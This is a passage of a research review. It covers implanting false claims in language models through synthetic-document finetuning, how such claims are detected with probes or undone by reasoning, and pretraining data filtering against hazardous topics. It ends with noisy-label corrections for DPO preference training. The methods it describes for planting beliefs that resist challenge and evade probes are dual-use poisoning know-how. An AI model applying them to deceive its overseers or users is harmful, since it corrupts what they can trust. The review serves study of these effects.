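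How well document training worked depended largely on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility before training, using the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation between the 24 claims. Plausible claims usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while results for egregious claims kept improving with more. For one egregious claim, about a made-up "ignore below" comment, the model's agreement in open questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

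The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the false law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a text stating the law, the same model called it false. The 222 + 222 argument describes the opposite workaround, in which the AI recites the false sum but calculates with the true one.

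Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but the claim spread to related questions much better when the documents came from many different prompts. Consistency with the invented background also helped. Replacing fictional experts with real institutions made no difference, which is unexpected given Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn to trust reliable sources. The source may not have mattered because none of the documents disputed the claim.

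Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice had little effect, weakening belief only in the egregious claims. The original model could recognize such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but evidently did not use that ability to discount them during training.

By contrast, a model trained on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend the claim was true stopped giving answers that fitted the claim once the researchers removed the instruction. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers.

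A model that is only role-playing can also pass tests of belief. In an informal replication, the same Llama model scored perfectly on four common tests when told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, and near-perfectly when a further instruction urged it to doubt the claim, although Slocum and colleagues' own pretending model did poorly under that kind of pressure. High scores on direct questions are therefore weak evidence that a claim has changed anything beyond the model's answers to them.

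### Reading the claim inside the model

A model could act as if a claim were true and still represent it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained it on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most claims passed after either prompting or document training, but the most egregious ones did not. Passing is not enough to show a lasting change, because the claims soon stopped holding in prompted models.

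In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and also used 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each claim. Including implanted true claims made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

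The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but after document training it missed all the false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. No single direction in the model's activations reliably separated these false claims from genuine knowledge.

The probe's ability to identify a claim as different does not show that the model rejects it. The probe relied partly on features that reflect how normal a statement is, and the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text. Some claims may therefore have stood out because of how the documents were written.

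### Does more reasoning expose the error?

If the 222 + 222 argument applied to these models, a model that reasoned for longer should find more contradictions and abandon more false claims. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six claims, two of them egregious, on Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They told the model to think critically and look for conflicts with other facts, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens.

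Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

Across three model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, also adopted them readily when trained on synthetic conversations. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method did not protect it.

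Models do correct themselves when claims are implanted in other ways. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) examined models trained on altered facts such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". Some gave the altered answer when they replied directly, but when they reasoned step by step, they recalled the new fact, called it fictional and went back to what they had learned in pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning reduced altered answers less in Llama 3.1, whose shorter reasoning gave it less opportunity to recall the conflicting fact.

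The paper attributes its result to the implausibility of the altered facts and the lack of supporting context. Implausibility alone can't explain why the result differs from Slocum and colleagues', because even their egregious claims survived longer reasoning. The supporting context may matter more. Thousands of training documents give reasons for the false claim as well as stating it, so a model that reasons about the claim can find support for either side. Training one model with supporting context and another without it, on the same claim, would test this.

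### Side effects on other knowledge

A model trained on a false claim can bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false reports about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, then asked it for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The model put the drug's invented trial results into the story. Mixing web pages into the training data made this happen less often. Starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model did not have to predict also helped, because the model learned to bring up the subject mainly after that tag.

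*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after training and found readable traces of the implanted claim, even when the models processed unrelated text. Training on fewer documents or mixing in ordinary text reduced these traces but also affected how strongly the training instilled the claim.

Neither effect means the model has become confused about what is true. A small 2025 probing study tested for such confusion more directly in Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. It trained them on one of three egregious falsehoods, then used a probe to estimate the probability that the model represented each of 40 simple statements as true. The table shows the average probability for true statements minus the average for false ones, so perfect separation would be 1.

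| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False advice on baking cakes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics whose results depend on location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Neutral dialogues (control) | not tested | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations (control) | not tested | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems (control) | not tested | 0.75 |

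Every falsehood reduced the separation, and retraining the probe did not remove the effect. The claim about mathematics, the closest of these to 222 + 222 = 555, had the largest effect in the larger model. It also came with 80,000 documents, twice as many as the cake claim, so its content may not explain why.

The control, which used ordinary mathematics problems with no implanted falsehood, reduced the separation between true and false statements by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.15 for the three false claims. A change of subject matter could therefore account for much of the reduction seen with the false claims. With only 40 test statements, two small models and three false claims, the study is weak evidence that falsehoods in particular reduce this separation.

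The same study tested whether training on each claim also affected related statements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, statements that the claim should make more likely became more probable in all three cases, but some unrelated statements shifted too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated statements shifted less, but the model often learned the false claim without adopting its consequences. The probability of the cake claim rose by 0.38, while that of its consequences fell by 0.02. Only the mathematics claim clearly affected related statements, with the probability of its consequences rising by 0.16 and that of their negations falling by 0.26.

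### Overwriting known facts

Slocum and colleagues gave each claim a detailed background. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) instead tried to overwrite 2,000 short facts at once. They used five kinds of facts, including capitals and authors, and replaced each answer with a wrong one, such as changing Germany's capital from Berlin to Paris.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two stages. The model first memorized pairs such as "Germany" and "Paris" joined by a meaningless symbol. It then learned from ordinary wordings of the question about capitals that the symbol stood for "capital". Afterwards, they asked about every fact in ten new wordings and looked for both the original and the false answer.

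| Answers after training | Facts the model knew before | Facts it did not know before |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false answer | 29.1% | 55.6% (false answer given) |
| Both answers | 37.2% | not reported separately |
| Only the correct answer | 12.2% | 7.1% (correct answer given) |
| Neither answer | 21.4% | 37.2% |

Before this training, the model knew roughly 30% of the facts. The false answer completely replaced the correct one for fewer than a third of these, so prior knowledge gave some protection. But the model kept the correct answer alone for only about one in eight. The most common result was that it kept both answers, as did Pham and colleagues' models trained on two biographies of the same person.

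For about a fifth of the known facts, training removed the correct answer without replacing it with the false one. The contradiction may not have caused this loss. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues taught the same model facts about invented people and places, which contradicted nothing it knew. At a learning rate that let the model pick out 91% of the new facts in a multiple-choice test, its score on unrelated older facts fell from 71% to 55%. When the model wrote its own answers, however, its accuracy on those older facts rose from 17% to 26%. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb old knowledge even when the new facts don't contradict it, and the size and direction of the change depend on the test.

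### False claims supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim in the slot before each document. They then tested the model on claims left out of its training.

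The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate also rose with more training, but only to about 0.6 after 4,000 claims.

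Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model would back down when challenged. They asked it about a claim, objected that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite and that it should correct itself. They ran this eight times for each of 25 claims, and counted a conversation as a success only if the model asserted the claim at the start and still asserted it after both objections.

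Models given a claim in the prompt failed this test more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Models failed most often on egregious claims and claims about events after the training cutoff. The score understates how firmly a model holds the claims it accepts, because it also counts claims the model never asserted as failures.

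The result for events after the cutoff differs from that for document training, where such claims were among the easiest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes these claims to the prompt because it knows nothing about the events. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, attributed most claims to the prompt. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it acted on about 90% of them, but at most 20% of the time did it do so without citing the prompt.

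Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when they translated a model's internal activity into vocabulary. In a Qwen3-8B model trained on documents about one false claim, such words rarely appeared for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. This is direct evidence that the training's effect was confined to the claim it targeted.

Some effects of the training spread beyond the claim itself. Models trained on documents about a single claim lost much of their ability to say whether things were real or fictional when asked about examples such as Hogwarts or an invented river. The model trained to take claims from its prompt kept most of this ability, and its scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Training on thousands of documents that treat one invention as fact may teach a model to call other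 invented things real, even if it can still recognize specific false statements.

### Exceptions, corrections and confusion

For models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters, the evidence best fits the view that a model learns a false claim as an exception, with partly contained effects on its other knowledge. When the claim is plausible and many varied documents support it, the model applies it to related questions and maintains it under most challenges, but still recognizes other falsehoods. Models commonly correct themselves only when the claim contradicts basic knowledge or appears without supporting context, and even then it depends on how the question is asked. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained, true and false answers mostly coexisted.

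The evidence that incoherence spreads is weaker, but one of the measures could hide the effect. Slocum and colleagues' judge labeled an answer ambiguous if it mixed the true and false accounts, and they excluded those answers from their scores. A muddled model would give more of them. Sutradhar and Roger kept such answers in the total, so their lower scores on hard claims are easier to interpret.

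The 222 + 222 argument is right that a claim's connections to other knowledge make it harder to implant, as the effect of plausibility shows. The premise that a capable reasoner checks its beliefs and repairs conflicts between them is the argument's weak point for these models, because Qwen3-32B seldom did so even when told to. The premise about learning from evidence remains untested, because none of these experiments let a model act on a false claim, see the result and train on it.

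## What models learn when facts are left out of the training data

When training data contains a false claim, it usually also contains text that contradicts the claim and can weaken its influence on the model. Selective omission removes the contradicting text, so a model can learn something misleading, or nothing at all, from text that is entirely accurate.

### Why the loss gives no sign of a gap

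Many methods for handling noisy labels flag examples with unusually high loss. A deleted example adds nothing to the loss, so these methods cannot detect that it is missing.

Suppose a model learns about a new medicine from 100 accurate reports, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. Frequency matching gives "favourable" a probability of 60%. If someone drops 30 of the unfavourable reports, the total loss becomes

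L(q) = −60 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 60/70, or about 86%. The lowest possible average loss per report also falls, from 0.673 to 0.410, so the model appears to fit its data better than before. A test set drawn from the same filtered source won't expose the problem, because about 86% of its reports will be favourable too.

More generally, if a fraction a of the favourable reports and a fraction b of the unfavourable ones survive, the removal multiplies the odds of "favourable" by a/b. In the example, a is 1 and b is 1/4, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6. Deleting reports at random makes a and b roughly equal, so the omissions cancel out much as independent errors do and the odds stay almost unchanged. Omissions that follow a pattern don't cancel out and can even reverse the top answer. Dropping 30 favourable reports instead of 30 unfavourable ones would leave 30 favourable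 against 40 unfavourable.

Filters built for other purposes can cause this kind of imbalance. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from a large web crawl through four filters that developers use to clean pretraining data. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, deleting those flagged by a blocklist of sexual vocabulary would remove 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively.

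Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure may not hold for filtered text in general. Stranisci and colleagues also measured only what the filters flag and did not train models on the filtered text. The shift from 60% to 86% is a prediction from the loss, though it fits Krestnikov's finding that models usually come to favor the more frequent of two conflicting answers.

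When a filter removes a whole topic from the training data, the model has no frequencies left to match. Its answers then depend on what it can infer from related text and on any text on the topic that the filter missed.

### Removing a hazardous topic

In the best-known test of this, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data.

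Their stricter filter discarded any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. They repeated some of the remaining text for the models trained on filtered data, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

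O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions that stand in for the hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice version, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model is never shown the options together, and the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

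| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topic, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous topic, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at about chance when the options were scored separately. In the multiple-choice format they stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because some questions can still be answered by clever guessing. The general average barely changed, and most of the small gain in the last column comes from a single reading test. However, even the unfiltered model scored at most 18 points above chance on the topic, so the experiment shows only that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning it.

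The filtered models lacked facts about the topic, but they could still answer questions on it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared omission with error by adding documents containing deliberately false biology to the filtered data. This did not convincingly lower the models' scores any further, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised them. They suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from these documents to guess better. The false statements were also unconnected, unlike the detailed false accounts that Slocum and colleagues used to implant claims.

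Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies, such as abusiveness, than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist misuse better than unfiltered models. Their tentative explanation is that scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge.

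### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents to remove a subject also discards harmless text, and it misses short passages on that subject in documents about something else. Models can learn from such passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology.

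Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier judged whether each token was medical, using the words on both sides of it. In one version of the method, the models still read the medical tokens but were not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. When filtering tokens and filtering whole documents damaged medical prediction equally, filtering tokens damaged biology prediction less.

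They measure the damage by how little computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With medical tokens replaced, the largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Training computation in these runs grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so their smallest model used about 900 times less than the largest, and the 7,000-fold figure appears to extrapolate beyond the models they trained. The finding that token filtering did better than document filtering is more certain, because it held at every size.

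On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Rathi and Radford also had a language model grade the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers three to four times less relevant and coherent, and they report a tenfold drop in correctness in one part of the paper and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

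### When the filter makes mistakes

A filter is itself a trained classifier, so its labels are noisy too. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels were also imperfect. To test the effect of such mistakes, they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first few added errors did the most damage, and further errors made little difference once the error rate was high.

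A rough calculation suggests that an increase in a filter's miss rate matters most when the rate is low. If the share of medical tokens it misses rises from 1% to 10%, the model's exposure to medical text grows tenfold, but a rise from 40% to 50% increases exposure by only a quarter. Independent errors don't cancel out, because a medical sentence that slips through by chance is still accurate medical text, and wrongly deleting a sentence about gardening doesn't undo what the model learned from the medical one.

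Errors in the labels used to train the filter are less harmful. Rathi and Radford gave every token its document's label, which marks many ordinary words as medical, but their filter was only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels also became more accurate than the weaker one, although a document classifier did not. The token classifier can average over many examples of each kind of word, much as an image classifier does with noisy labels.

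A developer with a poor filter can also lower its threshold so that it deletes anything faintly medical. This removes nearly all of the targeted text and much harmless text. Larger models then learn the permitted subjects from what remains, so with enough computation even a poor filter can work well, though the model loses some performance on everything.

### Deleted text that models still complete

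Filtering out a topic removes thousands of related documents at once. Deleting a single passage or fact is harder because the same content often exists elsewhere in another form.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document, and in about 152,000 cases it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

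When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of passages from the training data, the new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages word for word. They searched the data for a random handful of these and found near-duplicates of each one, such as copies with small differences. Deleting any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage cut the figure to about 1%. Many of the passages the model could still complete were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The results were similar for models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model recreated an original passage without a near-copy or an obvious pattern to follow.

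### Facts that survive the loss of their sentences

Facts are more redundant than exact wording because a page can support a fact without stating it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-2's architecture on two text collections, one of openly licensed writing and one of Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on facts that link two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings.

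For each fact a model had learned, researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both of the things the fact connects. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless it was very common, like France. They then trained new models on the remaining text. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the original data fell by less than four points in both cases.

| Training text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Learned facts, approximately | Learned facts lost |
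|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed writing | 18.8% | 15.1% | 113 | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 660 | 261 |

The small drop in accuracy understates the effect of the deletion. The new models lost 40 to 46% of the facts the originals had learned, but one also gained about 30 correct answers to other questions and the other about 160. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice format. With Warsaw gone from the training text, for example, a model is less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the losses and gains are probably due to chance, because each model was trained only once and the new models were trained on their data in a different order.

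Even so, more than half of the learned facts survived. This may be partly because the search missed unusual names and spellings, and partly because the model guessed from general associations. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which Wikipedia sentences had most influenced the original model's answers. Of the top-ranked sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two things and 19% mentioned both.

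Grammar was easier to remove than facts. Deleting all sentences with words like "anymore" in their usual negative contexts from the training data cut accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A short list of words is enough to find nearly every sentence relevant to this kind of grammar, but rarely every sentence relevant to a fact.

Two other experiments support the role of redundancy. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited the text that a model saw just before it learned certain facts. Removing every joint mention of a fact's two entities still left accuracy 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Removing all mentions of the entities stopped the learning completely, but it changed far more of the text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model could still answer questions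 in Persian after Persian sentences containing both the subject and the answer were removed. It was sometimes right in Persian about facts it got wrong in English, so it can't simply have translated them. Removing every mention of the subject worked better.

### Facts that no document states

A model may also infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". One example gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually shows which is correct.

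Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents giving the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, labelled City 50337. No single document identified the city. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour couldn't reveal it, and added small random errors to the distances. The fine-tuned model could still say that City 50337 was Paris, and it answered questions about the city's country and food much more accurately than a baseline that corrected for lucky guesses. It did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt.

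Other models in the study worked out from individual flips whether a coin was biased, or described a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the two were compared. Performance was unreliable, though, and the model failed completely on some functions.

Two features of these tests made inference easier. About 5,000 training examples pointed to each hidden place, probably far more than would point to a deleted fact. The models had also learned about Paris in pretraining, so they only had to attach a new name to it. Reconstructing knowledge that a filter had kept out from the start would be harder.

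Simpler inference is probably common. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Data to Knowledge* that text about other facts can contain enough information for a correct answer or an educated guess. A page that mentions someone's school, accent and favourite local football team narrows down their birthplace, even if the page never states it.

### Why larger models complicate the picture

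Filtering out a whole specialist subject works better than deleting the sentences that state one fact, because the broad filter also removes paraphrases of the fact and most of the hints from which a model could infer it. The effect of model size is harder to describe because it depends on the comparison.

Filtering a subject out of the training data widens the gap on that subject between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, and the gap is larger for larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, as did Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) for networks that predict missing parts of protein sequences, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test compared each model's ranking of the effects of mutations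 with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

The filtered models still improved by 0.071 on proteins they had never trained on, but the gap in these experiments widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. A larger filtered model can therefore perform better on the missing subject than a smaller filtered model, even if it is further behind the unfiltered model of its own size.

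Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts, which is a reason to take both possibilities seriously.

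### Ignorance or inconsistency

Most of the evidence suggests that a model with a gap in its knowledge fails to answer questions about the missing subject, rather than giving answers that conflict with one another. Scores fall towards chance on that subject and stay level on unrelated subjects.

Models can also distinguish the omitted subject from other subjects fairly well. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else. Models trained with medical tokens replaced declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. These models may only have needed to separate words they had been trained on from words they hadn't. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

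Models may still answer questions about facts left out of their training data, and those answers can be wrong. Some of the free-form medical answers were irrelevant or repetitive, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others were fluent but false. Rathi and Radford did not test whether a model gave the same false answer each time.

The clearest hint of inconsistency comes from the hidden cities. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris, and its distances to faraway cities were off by an average of 283 km. Its estimates were worse for cities within 2,000 km, the range that Treutlein and colleagues had left out of the training data. If the model had fully used its own answer, it would have drawn on what it knew about Paris. The researchers think it had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training examples. If so, the model failed to apply its knowledge, and the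 errors don't reflect a conflict between two beliefs.

Sindlinger and colleagues' scoring leaves the same ambiguity. A fact counts only if the model gets all three wordings right, so the model may no longer know a "lost" fact, or it may still get two of the three wordings right. Reporting results for each wording separately, for both filtered and unfiltered models, would show how often each happens.

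## Flipped and conflicting labels in preference training

In preference training, the only way to misjudge a pair of responses is to pick the worse one, so errors can't spread over many wrong labels as they do in an image dataset with many classes. Two judgments can also conflict without either being wrong, because people want different things from a chatbot.

### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In a flipped pair, the two responses are the wrong way round. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward r. An annotator then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

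σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The older procedure first trains a separate reward model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward, the language model that does best under the penalty satisfies

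r(x, y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z(x).

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to that prompt. This leaves the margin

m = β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

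The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is −ln σ(m), the binary cross-entropy, where m is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.14 and the loss is 0.626.

### How often annotators disagree

Preference labels are much less reliable than the labels in most image datasets. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot responses, are noisy.

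The disagreement rates of more than 30% mentioned earlier for two preference datasets could reflect flipped labels or differences in taste. Two annotators who each independently flip 18% of their labels would disagree on about 30% of pairs, but so could two careful annotators with different tastes. Collecting more pairs may not resolve differences in taste. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about preferences, because people are subjective and the same person may judge differently on another day.

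### Why flipped pairs gain influence

A DPO training step changes the model in proportion to

βσ(−m) × (gradient of ln π(y_w) − gradient of ln π(y_l)).

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so on a flipped pair it does the opposite of what the developer wants. The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the step and is largest when the model ranks the pair against its label. Cross-entropy similarly gives the most weight to labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting, so developers can't simply remove it.

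Suppose the model has learned to rank a certain kind of pair correctly, with margin s. A correctly labeled pair has weight σ(−s) and a flipped one has weight σ(s), which is e^s times as large. The table shows the effect when 20% of the labels are flipped.

| Size of the margin, s | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
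| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 65% |

At a margin of 1.39, which is ln 4, the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions and learning stops. The model then predicts the recorded preference with a probability of 80%, which is frequency matching again, and still ranks the responses correctly. A model that can tell individual pairs apart can lower the loss further by memorizing the flipped ones, and the large weights on those pairs now push it to do so.

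Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of concentration in Pythia-2.8B in *CompassDPO*. As DPO training went on, the 30% of pairs with the largest gradients in each batch accounted for a growing share of the total, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. They did not check how many of the dominant pairs had wrong labels, and some were probably correctly labeled but difficult.

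### Correcting for flips

The correction for a known flip rate described earlier carries over directly to preference pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to DPO and call the result rDPO. If L is the loss for the recorded order and L′ the loss for the reverse order, the corrected loss at flip rate ε is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε).

An older remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), smooths the labels instead. Its loss is (1 − ε)L + εL′, which gives the opposite preference a weight of ε in each pair. This formula differs from rDPO's in a sign and a constant, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε).

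Adding weight to every pair, even the flipped ones, favors the right direction on average because most pairs are labeled correctly. At 20% flips and a margin of 2, a correct pair has a weight of 0.45 and a flipped pair 1.21. The average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as DPO would give on clean labels.

Smoothing has the opposite effect because it softens labels that the flips have already softened. When 20% of labels are flipped and the model can't memorize individual pairs, cDPO settles at a predicted preference of 68% for pairs with a clear winner, compared with 80% for plain DPO. The ranking stays correct, but the model stays closer to the reference model than it would under plain DPO.

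Both methods assume the same flip rate for every pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate rate for each pair from features such as response length. Their method, FA-DPO, works like forward correction. If p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the recorded order, the loss is −ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. The next table compares the gradient weights, with ε set to 0.2 for every method that uses it.

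| Margin for the recorded order | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

Only FA-DPO gives less weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. If its estimate of ε for a pair exceeds 0.5, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite order. This protects against flipped labels but relies on the model's own ranking, so a correct label also loses influence when the model is confidently wrong.

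Other methods assess each pair by its margin alone. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with a running average and treats the label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, which keeps each label at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it, and otherwise reduces the weight or reverses the label. Both methods start with ordinary DPO because, before training, the margin contains no information about the label.

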